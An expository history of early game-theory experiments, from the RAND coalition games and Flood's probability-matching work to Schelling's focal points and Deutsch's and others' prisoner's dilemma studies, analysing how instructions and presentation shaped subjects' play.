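The experimenters wrote at length about influences that none of the theories include. Talkative players got into more coalitions, and aggressive ones often took over the bargaining for their side. Sometimes it mattered who shouted first when the umpire said "go". In the obviously symmetric games, players mostly wanted to avoid being left out, so they rushed to agree on something and hardly bargained. They hurried less when the same game was presented with its symmetry disguised, perhaps because some felt well off, and others badly off, whether or not they found a partner.

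Seating had no visible effect on coalitions among four players. With five, players who faced each other across the table tended to form coalitions, and with seven, only neighbours did. The experimenters found the larger games confused and less pleasant for the players, and described the seven-person runs as "simply explosions of coalition formations".

Players also made promises that the umpire never heard, and kept them. Two players often had an understanding that they would stick together, without any formal commitment. When a pair formally agreed, they usually settled how to divide their money but not what would happen if a third player joined. This never led to an argument, because the players split the difference, the same principle that Flood and Dresher had proposed in 1950. Being cooperative helped players get into coalitions, so it is hard to tell whether they were ignoring the instruction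 to be selfish or following it effectively.

The experimenters could not say whether their results supported the main theory at stake, von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In that theory, one division overturns another if some coalition can secure it and all the coalition's members prefer it. A "solution" is a set of divisions in which none overturns another and every division outside the set is overturned by one inside it. A game can have many solutions, and the theory does not specify which division in a solution the players will choose, so a single result can't show much. On one interpretation, a solution describes a stable social order. The experimenters thought that to test this, they would need to have the same people play the same game repeatedly until the outcomes settled down, and then check whether any of those outcomes overturned another.

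For future experiments, however, they advised against keeping the same players together. In the passage Roth quotes, they warn that people tend to treat a series of games as a single, more complicated game. Nash had the same objection to the 1950 experiment. Whether to follow this advice depends on the theory being tested. Rotating the players suits a theory about a single game, but it would break up the social order that von Neumann and Morgenstern's solutions might describe.

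The experimenters also recommended non-symmetric games, in which there would be "no obviously fair method of arbitrating". Roth takes this to mean that a sense of fairness can outweigh the money, so that people play a different game from the intended one. The experimenters' own data suggest that asymmetry only partly solves this problem. In the plain non-symmetric game, the two highest earners got equal shares in five of the eight runs. The game as a whole had no obvious fair division, but any two players negotiating could still agree on half each.

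Luce and Raiffa were more worried about the procedure. They doubted that anyone could work out a sophisticated response in ten minutes, and suggested that players communicate by telephone or in writing to remove the effects of seating. Anonymity might also make players more ruthless. These changes would bring the experiment closer to the theory, but some would remove the social pressures people usually bargain under.

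### Luce's stability rule

Luce thought the results made more sense once he grouped them by coalition. His theory, ψ-stability, describes an outcome by which coalitions form and how much each player gets. It also needs a rule about which new coalitions the players would consider. An outcome is stable if no coalition the rule allows could earn more than its members already get in total.

Luce first tried a rule that let any coalition consider adding one player or expelling one. In the non-symmetric game, this leaves only one stable division, which gives the four players .25, .50, .25 and 0. At those shares, every pair has exactly what it could earn by itself. Almost all the predictions failed.

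Luce then went back to the experimenters' description of how coalitions grew and chose a narrower rule. A coalition could still expel a member, but it could add only a player who was not already in another coalition, so once players had formed two pairs, neither pair could take a member from the other.

For a coalition of three, the new rule usually means that no member can take more than they add to its earnings. Players 2 and 3 can earn 3/4 without player 4, so player 4 can take at most 1/4. By the same reasoning, player 3 can take at most 1/2 and player 2 at most 3/4. In one run, players 2, 3 and 4 divided the prize .43, .43 and .15, which is stable. In another, they divided it .40, .30 and .30, which is unstable because player 4 took more than 1/4.

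With this rule, 28 of the 32 runs fit the theory. But ten of them ended in two pairs, and in that case the rule requires only that each pair divide what it has earned, which every pair did. Luce and Raiffa therefore excluded those ten, along with a run in which all four players joined and split the prize equally, leaving 18 successes in 21 runs.

This score is much better than chance. About five of the 21 divisions would have been stable if the same trios had picked at random from all the possible ones, and 11 would have been if they had always split the prize into equal thirds.

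The players may have reached stable outcomes without looking for them. The experimenters had described a simpler routine, in which a strong pair forms, splits its earnings evenly and then splits the difference with a newcomer. If each of the 21 trios had begun with its highest-earning pair, on the plain scale, and given the newcomer half of what he or she added, 19 of the resulting divisions would have been stable by Luce's rule. The two exceptions are both coalitions of players 1, 2 and 3, for which the rule allows only one division. One of those coalitions divided the prize .13, .44 and .44, as the routine predicts, and it is one of the three failures of Luce's rule.

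Luce had also read about these habits before he chose his rule, so the 18 successes are a weak test of it. He and Raiffa are fairly open about this, concluding only that some rule fits nearly all the outcomes and adding that others might fit better. They also point out that a variant of Milnor's theory of "reasonable" outcomes, which limits what groups of players should get, leads to the same restrictions without requiring a choice of rule. That makes the restrictions look less arbitrary, but Luce would still have needed to fix the rule in advance and run new games to test whether they predict outcomes. Another of Milnor's limits failed badly, since in most runs at least one group of players got more than the limit allowed.

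Luce and Raiffa took the three failures as further evidence that the players had not fully understood the non-symmetric game in its disguised form. But according to the notes to their own results, all three failures came from the plain version. Either the notes or the argument must be wrong, and their discussion of the averages matches the notes. If the notes are right, every disguised run fits the theory, and the failures are no evidence that the disguise confused the players.

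Their broader conclusion, that both presentation and strategy influence play, doesn't depend on those three runs. The differences in who formed coalitions support it, as do the equal divisions that appeared only in the plain symmetric game, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight subjects.

Luce and a colleague, Ernest Adams, later suggested measuring the game that each player perceives. The experimenter would ask people which of two coalitions they would rather join if chance decided which member they would be. Some of the choices would include gambles between coalitions. If the answers were consistent enough, the experimenter could calculate what each person thought every coalition was worth. Luce and Raiffa expected these values to differ from the announced earnings when the game was disguised. If so, the two forms would not be equivalent for the players. But they doubted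 that people could answer such demanding questions consistently.

### Milnor's doubts

The experiments seem to have put Milnor off the subject. Sylvia Nasar describes Milnor as particularly disillusioned in *A Beautiful Mind*, her biography of Nash. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) reproduces a passage in which she writes that Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction and found their strong assumptions about rationality especially damaging.

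The same post quotes an essay Milnor wrote after Nash won the Nobel Prize in 1994. Milnor noted that players are seldom completely rational, seldom understand the rules precisely and seldom know everything about each other's aims. He thought it reasonable to say that people should rank gambles by their average utility, but doubted that they do. He thought no simple mathematical theory could be complete, because the players' psychology and the way they interact might be crucial. The shouting and the seating at RAND are examples of both.

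*John Nash and “A Beautiful Mind”* (Milnor, 1998), a review of Nasar's book, was harsher about von Neumann and Morgenstern. As far as Milnor knew, no study like the one at RAND had found much correlation between their solutions and the real world. But he called Nash's thesis on equilibrium "nothing short of revolutionary" as a contribution to understanding the world, and thought equilibrium theory gave the best available description of what is likely to happen in a competitive situation. Part of his evidence came from biology, where the theory has had some success with animals that do not reason about their opponents. He also quoted the economist Ken Binmore's remark that people who reach an equilibrium typically do so by trial and error too.

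## 1952: Flood's argument that "irrational" subjects had been told too little

At the 1952 Santa Monica seminar whose proceedings included the report on coalitions, the psychologist William Estes described a much simpler experiment. People repeatedly guessed which of two things would happen next, such as which of two lights would come on. They had no opponent and nobody to bargain with. After many trials, they guessed each outcome about as often as it occurred.

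This habit, now called probability matching, leads to more wrong guesses than necessary. Suppose the left light comes on 70 per cent of the time, in random order, and the right light comes on otherwise. In *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, Koehler and James (2014) compare matching with always guessing left. Someone who guesses left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent is correct 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), while someone who always guesses left is correct 70 per cent of the time.

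Estes had a formula that also covered options whose chances of winning do not add up to one. It predicts that people choose each option in inverse proportion to how often it fails. The left light fails to appear 30 per cent of the time and the right light 70 per cent, so the formula predicts 7 guesses of left for every 3 of right. If one option wins half the time and the other never wins, the formula predicts that people choose the first two-thirds of the time. They would then win a third of the time, instead of the half they would win by always choosing the first.

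Some game theorists in the audience called this behaviour irrational. The best strategy was to choose the same option every time, and they thought people should eventually learn to do so. Merrill Flood, who had spoken at the seminar about his own experiments, disagreed. He wrote up his two replies that November in *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* (1952).

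### A perfect score and a hidden pattern

Flood first replied that the game theorists did not know what the subjects wanted. In the theory, a player maximises the average score, but some people may care more about getting everything right. One of his subjects, whom he describes as very intelligent, chose repeatedly between an option that won 90 per cent of the time and one that won 10 per cent. She told him that her only hope of a perfect score was to choose them in those proportions and be lucky every time.

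Whether she was right depends on how the experimenter produces the wins. If the better option has an independent 90 per cent chance of winning on each of ten trials, always choosing it gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect score, and switching once cuts that to about 4 per cent. But the equipment Flood describes fixed the number of wins in advance. If the better option wins exactly nine times and the other wins only on the remaining trial, always choosing the better one scores nine for certain. Switching once, at random, gives a one-in-ten chance of scoring ten and otherwise scores eight, for an average of 8.2. Only someone who cared more about a perfect score than a high average would take that gamble, and Flood himself considered this a weak defence of matching.

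Flood's second reply was that Estes had told his subjects too little. If the odds are constant, it is best to stick to the option that has won more often. Someone who suspects that the odds change, or that the wins follow a pattern, has a reason to keep trying both options, because settling on one means learning nothing more about the other. Flood added that neither game theory nor statistics had an accepted rule for how to play when the odds might change. He thought that what people and animals actually do might even be a good solution.

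When Flood asked about the instructions, Estes paraphrased them, and Flood noticed that they did nothing to suggest that the odds were constant. Flood had stressed this in his own instructions, and he thought it had helped his subjects settle on one option. The game theorists had worked out the best strategy for the intended game, in which the odds never changed, but Estes's subjects had no way of knowing that they were playing that game.

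The argument fits Flood's experiments better than Estes's. Flood's subjects saw only the result of the option they chose, so they had to give up some wins to learn about the others. Estes's subjects saw which light came on whatever they guessed, so they could look for a pattern while always guessing the more common light. Koehler and James raise this objection to similar explanations of later experiments. Guessing the rarer light makes sense only when a person thinks they have found a pattern and wants to test it.

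Estes's own explanation was similar to Flood's. According to Suppes, Estes's chapter in the proceedings mentions that subjects did not know whether the order of events was random or systematic. Suppes also objected that the subjects risked nothing, so they might have guessed differently for money, and that nobody had worked out the best strategy for someone who knew only what Estes had told them.

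### The punchboard pilot

Flood then ran a pilot experiment to see if he could produce either kind of behaviour by changing what people believed about the odds. Each subject played ten sheets, each with 100 rows of the digits 1 to 9, and punched out one digit per row. The subject won if a 1 showed through the hole and lost if a 0 showed. Each of the nine columns had its own rate of winning, which stayed the same for the whole sheet.

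The instructions for the nine-choice task explained how the odds worked. In the two-choice task, subjects could use only two of the columns, and the instructions did not mention constant odds. But the tasks also differed in other ways:

| | Nine-choice task | Two-choice task |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Ten | Two |
| Constant odds | Flood stressed them | Flood did not mention them |
| Rates of winning | Flood drew them at random | Flood chose them to cover a wide range |
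| After 100 rows | Subjects divided another 100 plays among the columns in advance | The sheet ended |

The instructions pointed out that a subject could put all of the extra 100 plays on one column, which is the strategy the game theorists recommended. The nine-choice subjects therefore got a hint as well as information about the odds. One of the two-choice subjects had previously done a nine-choice sheet, and so had read the explanation that the two-choice instructions left out.

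Both sets of instructions asked for as many wins as possible. They also told subjects that Flood would compare their average score with those of the other subjects and of a simulated rat, and would send them everyone's names and scores if they wished. A subject who wanted to top that list might take risks that would lower their score on average.

The two subjects in the two-choice task played very differently. On one sheet, the columns won 79 and 59 per cent of the time, and Estes's formula predicts that a subject will choose the better column 66 per cent of the time. One subject chose it 97 per cent of the time and the other 66 per cent. The second subject stayed close to the formula on most of his sheets. He told Flood he was convinced there was a pattern and might find it if he kept looking. This fits Flood's argument, but this subject also spent the last 28 rows of one sheet on a column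 that never won.

Flood suspected that the other subject was satisfied with any column that won at least half the time and stopped looking once he found one. On this man's first sheet, neither column won that often, and he made 42 tries at the one that never won.

The nine-choice subjects should have settled on the best column if constant odds were all they needed to know, yet most were still trying other columns through much of each sheet. But some columns were hard to tell apart. On one sheet, the best three won 98, 95 and 90 per cent of the time. Flood therefore grouped columns with similar win rates and compared the choices with the formula again.

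On another sheet, nine of the subjects put an average of 85 per cent of their choices on the best group, compared with about two-thirds under the formula. Flood excluded the tenth subject from his averages because that person's choices were so unlike everyone else's. As in the RAND bargaining games, the average is misleading, because six of the nine chose the best group every time and a seventh did so 96 per cent of the time, but the other two chose it only 41 and 25 per cent of the time.

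In the summary at the front of his report, Flood wrote that subjects seemed to search more among poorer options when they believed the situation could change. He was much more cautious when discussing the tables. He doubted that the nine-choice results supported Estes's formula, and doubted even more that they ruled it out. He wanted a larger and better-run experiment before drawing any real conclusions. It would start with three options that had clearly different odds, and he would try to find out exactly which instructions made the difference only once he could produce either behaviour at will.

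In *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952), written a month later, Flood still suspected that people who switch after a win are checking whether the odds have changed. He admitted that no available learning model could represent such a search. He now preferred experiments in which people made short series of choices, and he made every effort to convince them that each series was independent of the last.

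### People against the stat-rat

The simulated rat in the instructions was a learning rule that Flood called the "stat-rat". Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, the statistician who had measured utilities with Nogee, had developed the rule to fit experiments on rats. *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* (1952) describes how Flood used it.

The stat-rat keeps a probability for each option, and another for making no choice, which Flood called "thinking". When an option wins, it gains a tenth of the probability of everything else and loses a hundredth of its own. Suppose nine options and thinking each start at 0.10. A win raises the chosen option to 0.099 + 0.09, or about 0.19. A loss changes the probabilities much less. The rule does not detect patterns and contains no information about the payoffs or the opponent.

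Three people each played a zero-sum game against the stat-rat, with three strategies on each side. Flood did not show them the payoff table, but he told them exactly how he had used random numbers to choose it, and that their opponent was a rat in mathematical form. They won 6 of 19 plays, 5 of 25 and 10 of 20, so the stat-rat beat two of them and tied with the third. The equilibrium in each game was for each side to stick to a single strategy, but the players had to discover this by trial and error. Flood thought the games were too short to support any conclusion.

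A player who knows the opponent can also do better by departing from equilibrium. Flood pointed out that in matching pennies, someone who knows the stat-rat's rule can usually calculate which side it is more likely to show next, and can win more by playing against that side than by choosing at random.

In another experiment, people played Morra, a game in which players hold up fingers and guess how many the opponent will show. Flood told them only that the game was symmetric, that each side had nine strategies and that the opponent would not use an equilibrium strategy. The opponent used the same strategy every time. One subject, who knew no game theory, won 57 per cent of 372 plays. The stat-rat won 48 and 49 per cent in two much shorter runs.

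Flood also had two experts in the relevant mathematics choose among nine columns 1,000 times. They took 133 and 204 plays to settle on one column for good, which suggests that the 100 rows in his pilot were too few. Even a subject who was sure the odds were constant could have had good reason to still be exploring after 100 plays.

Flood ran the stat-rat ten times on a separate nine-column game. In nine runs, it came to choose the best column almost exclusively within 200 steps. In the tenth, it became stuck on a column that won only a little over a third of the time. The stat-rat usually ended up with the strategy the game theorists had expected of Estes's subjects, although it had no beliefs about whether the odds were constant. Flood still doubted that such a rule would adequately describe human learning.

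### Later experiments on matching

Several later experiments support Flood's suspicion that people match because they are looking for a pattern. Koehler and James's review cites a 1960 experiment by Morse and Runquist in which emphasising randomness led people to choose the more likely option more often. It also describes a 2008 experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler, who gave people a random sequence followed without a break by one with a pattern. Those who had matched during the random sequence were better at finding the pattern.

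Green, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, gave people different cues about how outcomes were produced but kept the outcomes statistically identical. The cues strongly affected people's choices. They also simulated a learner that started with plausible but mistaken beliefs about the process and always chose the option it calculated to be best. This learner also matched probabilities. Such beliefs are natural because, as *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* explains, random sequences and constant odds are both rare in everyday life.

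But suggesting a pattern does not always have the effect Flood expected. In one experiment, students told that the lights followed a system chose the more common light more often than students told that the order was random. The first group seems to have expected the common light to follow the rare one, which happened to be a good guess.

A bigger problem for Flood's explanation is that many people match even when they know the odds. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2013) find this remarkable, since a full description of the odds is enough to work out the best strategy before the first choice. In one of Koehler and James's experiments, a coin lay under one cup in each of ten pairs, with the cup determined by rolling a die that had seven green faces and three red ones. Guessing green every time was the most common response, but guessing seven greens and three reds was also common. When the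 researchers later described both strategies, over 40 per cent of those who had matched picked all-green as the better one. People who compared the two strategies before playing were less likely to match.

Koehler and James think people first work out what to expect from the whole series, seven greens and three reds, and then make their guesses fit. They tested this by having some people play one game ten times and others play ten different games with the same odds. In the repeated game, 38 per cent matched the odds exactly, compared with 3 per cent in the different games. Changing odds or hidden patterns can't explain that difference, because both groups knew the odds of every game.

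Instructions can affect these choices without adding information about the odds. In a 2007 experiment by Kogler and Kühberger, people guessed the colours of five cards from a deck whose composition they knew. When the researchers compared the task to a lottery, 15 per cent chose the most common colour every time. When they called it a test of statistical competence and advised people to reconsider their first answers, 43 per cent did so.

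## 1957 to 1965: labels, instructions and the dispute over how much people cooperate

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed improving the experiments with coloured lights by adding a partner who would plant a pattern for the guesser to find, so that the habit of looking for patterns would help them both. Game theory had left out this skill, but he thought many real conflicts call for it because the two sides often can't talk freely yet share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes.

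### Choosing the same thing

Schelling first reported his own experiments in 1957. They were questionnaires with imaginary prizes, which he gave to what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents", usually about 40 people per question.

Some questions involved no conflict. In one, each person named heads or tails and won a prize if a partner named the same. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6, so two of these people picked at random would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins. When asked where they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling noted that this might be because he found them in New Haven, Connecticut. Nearly everyone chose to meet at noon.

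These answers are focal points, outcomes that players settle on because they stand out to all of them. A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. People asked to pick any positive number tend to pick a variety of favourites, such as 3, 7, 13 and 100. But when Schelling asked people to pick the number that others would pick, two-fifths of them chose 1, which stands out because it is the smallest positive whole number.

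In other questions the players' interests partly conflicted. In one, two people each claimed a share of $100 without communicating. If the claims came to $100 or less, both got what they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. This is consistent with the equilibrium prediction, but so is a split of $99 and $1. Any two claims that add up to $100 are a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. We also can't tell from this result why people chose $50, because it is both the obvious split and the fair one.

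A three-player question helps separate these explanations. The players had the letters A, B and C, and each wrote down the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second got $2 and the third got $1. Otherwise nobody got anything. Nine of the 12 A's, 10 of the 12 B's and 14 of the 16 C's chose alphabetical order.

Roth points out that this is hard to explain by anything except the prominence of alphabetical order. Every order pays the three players unequally, so a wish to be fair gives nobody a reason to prefer ABC to CBA. The C's accepted the smallest prize because they expected the others to write ABC too, and a dollar is better than nothing. Five of the seven people who chose another order put themselves in a worse position than they would have had in ABC. At the rates Schelling observed, three players with different letters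 would agree about 55 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 36 if they chose at random among the six possible orders.

The person a focal point favours can get most of the benefit. In another version of heads or tails, matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails paid A $2 and B $3. About 70 per cent of both groups chose heads. If they had been paired at random, the A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25. If everyone had tossed a coin instead, both groups would have averaged $1.25, so the whole gain from coordinating went to the A's. The B's were still right to choose heads, because most of the A's did.

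Schelling also showed that a story could move the focal point. He told one player that their income was $100 and the other that theirs was $150, and asked them to divide a tax of $25 without communicating. If their offers fell short, each had to pay the full $25. Mathematically, this is the $100 question with a smaller sum, since the players are in effect dividing a possible refund of $25. Yet 12 of 16 people divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to equal shares. He took this to mean that the extra details had made the incomes stand out less. If a preference for fair taxation explained the proportional split, facts about people's needs should have led to more complicated divisions, not equal shares.

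Later experimenters found that focal points are less reliable than the alphabet question suggests. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported that people coordinated well on prominent labels when both players earned the same from every match, but failed much more often when one earned even slightly more than the other. Schelling's players played for imaginary money, which may have made the smaller prize easier to accept.

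### What the matrix leaves out

The alphabet question, written as a table of payoffs, has 216 cells, one for each combination of the three players' orders. Nothing in the payoffs distinguishes ABC from the other orders. In Nash's theory of bargaining and Luce and Raiffa's account of cooperative games, the players' labels are irrelevant to the solution. Schelling objected that players in a game like this can do better than chance only by using the labels.

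His objection does not apply to zero-sum games. In chess, it makes no difference what the pieces look like, because if the design helped one player, the other would have a reason to play in a way that cancelled the effect. But suppose the players also score for the pieces they have left at the end, so both want to avoid wasteful exchanges, and neither knows exactly which squares and pieces the other values. Then it may matter whether the experimenter calls the game "war" or "gold rush", because the name can suggest limits that both players will respect.

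Schelling predicted that people would respond to such details, and he also argued that rational players should use them, because players who ignore them earn less. So when a story leads people in an experiment to depart from theory, they may be using it to earn more rather than being distracted from the payoffs.

He read Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game in this way. The two players had to find a pattern of play that would divide the winnings, and they could propose one only through their moves. Negotiating this way cost them money whenever they failed to coordinate. On this reading, Alchian's lone defections were proposals as well as attempts to win more, and Williams may have misunderstood some of them.

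Roth concludes that details no theory mentions can affect the results, and that experimenters must decide whether to study them or keep them out. If the three players had been labelled with colours instead of letters, they would have had no alphabetical order to follow. In their 1960 bargaining experiments, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker kept the players anonymous to exclude social influences.

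### The argument with Kahn and Mann

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about political war games in the 1950s, when each group built its own. They disputed whether international politics was a science that quantitative games could predict, or an art in which games could at best help people understand judgement and intuition.

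Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, and Irwin Mann were writing a book on military planning at the time. Its chapter on game theory, which RAND issued separately as *Game Theory* (1957), covers games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. Another chapter, on war gaming, discusses whether experimental games can in principle produce empirical evidence. In *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (1961), Schelling wrote that his questionnaires and his plans for further experiments were "at variance" with Kahn and Mann's view.

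Evidence from war games is open to doubt because the designers decide what each side wants and what each weapon does, so the outcome may only reflect their assumptions. A professor playing the Soviet Union may also act differently from Soviet leaders. Schelling agreed that nobody could simulate a limited war in a laboratory or apply experimental results directly to a real one. He thought of his proposed experiments as basic research on how people communicate and understand each other.

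Schelling argued for experiments by distinguishing zero-sum games from other games. A theorist can solve a zero-sum game alone, because each side can protect itself without understanding the other. But the only way to find out whether two people looking at the same ink blot can settle on the same picture is to ask two people. Schelling compared trying to deduce the answer to trying to prove that a joke is funny. Two theorists could test the question on each other, but they would then be the subjects of an experiment.

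For this reason, he thought that even advice on how to play well needs evidence, since people who follow a theory should not do worse than ordinary people do without it. He also pointed out that strategists already relied on games of a kind. Those who argued about whether good communication would help keep a war limited had mostly imagined how both sides would behave, without finding out how even two people in a room would.

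Schelling's case is strongest for questions like that of the ink blot, where the laboratory players do what he wanted to study, and weaker when the players stand in for somebody else. His plans included both kinds. In one of his games, two players with maps of the United States each placed 100 chips on the states, five at a time. Opposing chips in the same state cancelled out, and the players finally earned money for their remaining chips and the states they held. Neither knew how much the other valued each state. Such a game could show whether people find stable boundaries without talking, but a conclusion about armies would need further evidence.

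### Deutsch's three instructions

Schelling wanted to know how players work out what to expect from each other. In *Trust and suspicion* (1958), Morton Deutsch, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied whether they trust each other. He had looked through half a dozen leading social psychology textbooks without finding "trust" in any index. As far as he knew, nobody had studied trust experimentally before.

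He used a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, in imaginary money:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 9, 9 | −10, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, −10 | −9, −9 |

Everyone saw the same payoffs, but Deutsch gave different groups different aims. He told some players to care about their partner's winnings as well as their own, and others to care only about their own. He told a third group to win as much as they could and also to do better than the other player. Some pairs could send each other notes before choosing. The approximate rates of cooperation when they played a single round were:

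| Aim in the instructions | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' winnings | 89% | 97% |
| Own winnings only | 35% | 71% |
| Own winnings and beating the other | 13% | 29% |

Deutsch had kept the intended payoffs fixed and changed the perceived game. Someone who cares equally about both players' winnings adds the two numbers in each cell. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy, because it gives a total of 18 rather than 0 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −18 if the other player defects. Someone who cares only about their lead over the other player subtracts the other's number from their own. Defecting then improves the lead by 20 whatever the other player does, and the game becomes zero-sum. Most players in the first and third groups therefore did what game theory predicts for people with the aims Deutsch had given them.

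The middle group is harder to explain, because a player who cares only about their own winnings should always defect. But Deutsch's payoffs make cooperating unusually cheap. It costs a player 1 and gives the partner 19, so anyone who values the partner's dollar at more than about five cents does better by cooperating. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in the first table of this report, they would have to value it at more than 67 cents for cooperating to be better whatever the partner does. A little goodwill towards the partner, despite the instructions, could account for the 35 per cent. The notes are further evidence that players did not follow their instructions to the letter, since promises were not binding and a purely selfish player would have ignored them.

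Other psychologists adopted Deutsch's interpretation of the moves. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues described cooperating as a way to show trust and defecting as a way to show suspicion. They also noted that the usual game forces players to cooperate completely or not at all. "Trust" and "suspicion" fit the middle group best, because a player who wants the partner to do well doesn't need trust to cooperate, and one who wants to win will defect even against a completely trustworthy partner.

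Players also had trouble reading each other's moves. Schelling cites an experiment in which Deutsch had pairs play twice. Some players defected the first time and found that their partner had cooperated. They tended to decide that the partner did not care or did not understand how to play, instead of responding in kind. Cooperation meant as an offer thus looked like a mistake to the other player. Deutsch and others also found that selfish and competitive players took advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally.

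### Giving up money to stay ahead

*Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games* (Scodel, Minas and colleagues, 1959) reports an experiment at Ohio State University in which pairs of students played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly for small sums. The researchers did not tell the students to compete, yet the students defected more often than they cooperated, and practice did not lead most pairs to cooperate.

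Backward induction predicts mutual defection in a game of known length, but the group's next experiments cast doubt on whether the earlier result supported the theory. *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II* (Minas, Scodel and colleagues, 1960) included games in which a player could gain nothing by defecting except a better score than the partner's, and many players still defected.

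A game with this property might have the following payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. But it turns a tie into a lead of 2 against a cooperator, and a deficit of 2 into a tie against a defector. A player who wants money will therefore cooperate, while one who wants to finish ahead of the other will defect. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of player would defect.

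The Ohio State players may simply have found winning more interesting than a few pennies. Schelling had warned that two people playing each other tend to treat the game as a contest between them, and remarked that games with shared interests are no fun unless the players can jointly take real money from the house. He proposed that each person play several others in turn and be ranked by total winnings. Defecting to beat one partner would then lower a player's total and help rivals elsewhere. This makes people compete over the score the experimenter cares about, but in a small group a player could still improve their rank by holding down a close rival.

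One way to check this explanation is to compare the Ohio State results with Deutsch's. The Ohio State students defected at a rate closer to that of his competitive group than to that of his cooperative group. But the studies also differed in their payoffs, number of rounds and students. A better check would have been to give the Ohio State students Deutsch's three sets of instructions and see which set left their defection rate unchanged.

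### Lave's comparison of the laboratories

In their 1957 book, Luce and Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though backward induction leads to defection. By 1960, experimenters who found little cooperation had concluded that the conjecture had no support.

Lester Lave tried to defend it in the RAND paper, where he attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique. He described how he had obtained his own higher rates of cooperation, and concluded that economists and psychologists used different techniques because they wanted to know different things.

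The experiments already described show how that could happen. An economist who wants to know whether self-interest leads people to cooperate needs players who care about their own earnings, and so will try to make the money matter to them. A psychologist such as Deutsch instead varies what players care about. Both can run sound experiments on the same payoffs and get different rates of cooperation, because there is no single rate at which people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

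Lave's results refute the claim that people never learn to cooperate in a repeated game. They can't establish the conjecture in general, because he was looking for conditions that would produce more cooperation. The word "reasonable" also makes the conjecture hard to test. If players defect, a defender of the conjecture can always say that they were not reasonable, or that the experimenter failed to explain the game. To rule out these explanations, someone would have to specify the right conditions in advance and then find that people cooperate under those conditions and not under others.

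### Long runs, with and without the matrix

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah did more than anyone else to vary the conditions systematically. Their book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965) reports the long games between University of Michigan students that were compared with Alchian and Williams's game earlier in this report.

Cooperation in these games depended on the number of rounds played as well as on the payoffs. It usually fell at first, as players who tried cooperating met defectors and gave up, but later recovered. Pairs tended to settle into long stretches of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the average across all pairs described few of them well. An experimenter who stopped during the early decline would have concluded that practice makes people less cooperative, while one who looked only at the later rounds would have concluded the opposite. Differences in the length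 of the game could therefore account for some of the disagreement that Lave had tried to explain.

Rapoport and Chammah also compared pairs who could see the payoff matrix throughout with pairs who had to learn the payoffs from the results of each round. Those who could see the matrix cooperated more. This counts against the idea that people cooperate because they misunderstand the payoffs, since keeping the numbers in front of them should then have brought them closer to equilibrium.

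One possible explanation comes from Schelling. When the matrix is displayed, each player can see that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, and knows that the other can see it too. Players without the matrix may never find this out. A pair who start by defecting see only the payoff for mutual defection, and a player who tries cooperating alone gets the worst payoff in the game. But players who see the matrix can also see that defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, so the effect must depend on which comparison they make as well as on the information itself.

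Andrew Colman later suspected that the matrix was part of the problem because it made the task so unlike ordinary life. In *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games* (1979), he had 80 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, in four forms with equivalent payoffs. One was a plain matrix, two others had players earn money or try to keep money they already had, and the fourth presented the same choices as a realistic situation. People cooperated less in the realistic version than in the abstract ones, and the same was true when 120 people played a three-person version.

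To find out whether players wanted the payoffs he had assigned, Colman also had them rate their satisfaction with the results and checked how closely the ratings followed the payoffs. Someone who is pleased by a low score, or annoyed by a high one, is probably playing for something else. In a zero-sum game, the ratings followed the payoffs less closely in the lifelike version than in the abstract one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they followed the payoffs most closely in the lifelike version, although the difference between versions was not significant. So a realistic story does not reliably make players care more or less about the intended payoffs.

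### Trying to please the experimenter

Deutsch told his subjects what to aim for. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne argued that subjects also try to work out what an experimenter wants when nobody has told them. He called the clues they use "demand characteristics", which might include the instructions, the equipment, rumours about the study and the experimenter's manner.

Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each needing 224 additions, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Orne then had people tear every sheet they completed into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They kept going for hours, and when he asked why, they generally supposed that the task had some purpose, such as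 testing their endurance.

This matters for the prisoner's dilemma because students who play it in a laboratory will wonder what it is for. They may try to win if they decide it tests cleverness, or cooperate if they decide it tests character, and neither choice would then show much about how they treat people elsewhere. But Orne's tasks show that subjects will obey an experimenter, which is not quite the same as guessing the hypothesis and helping to confirm it.

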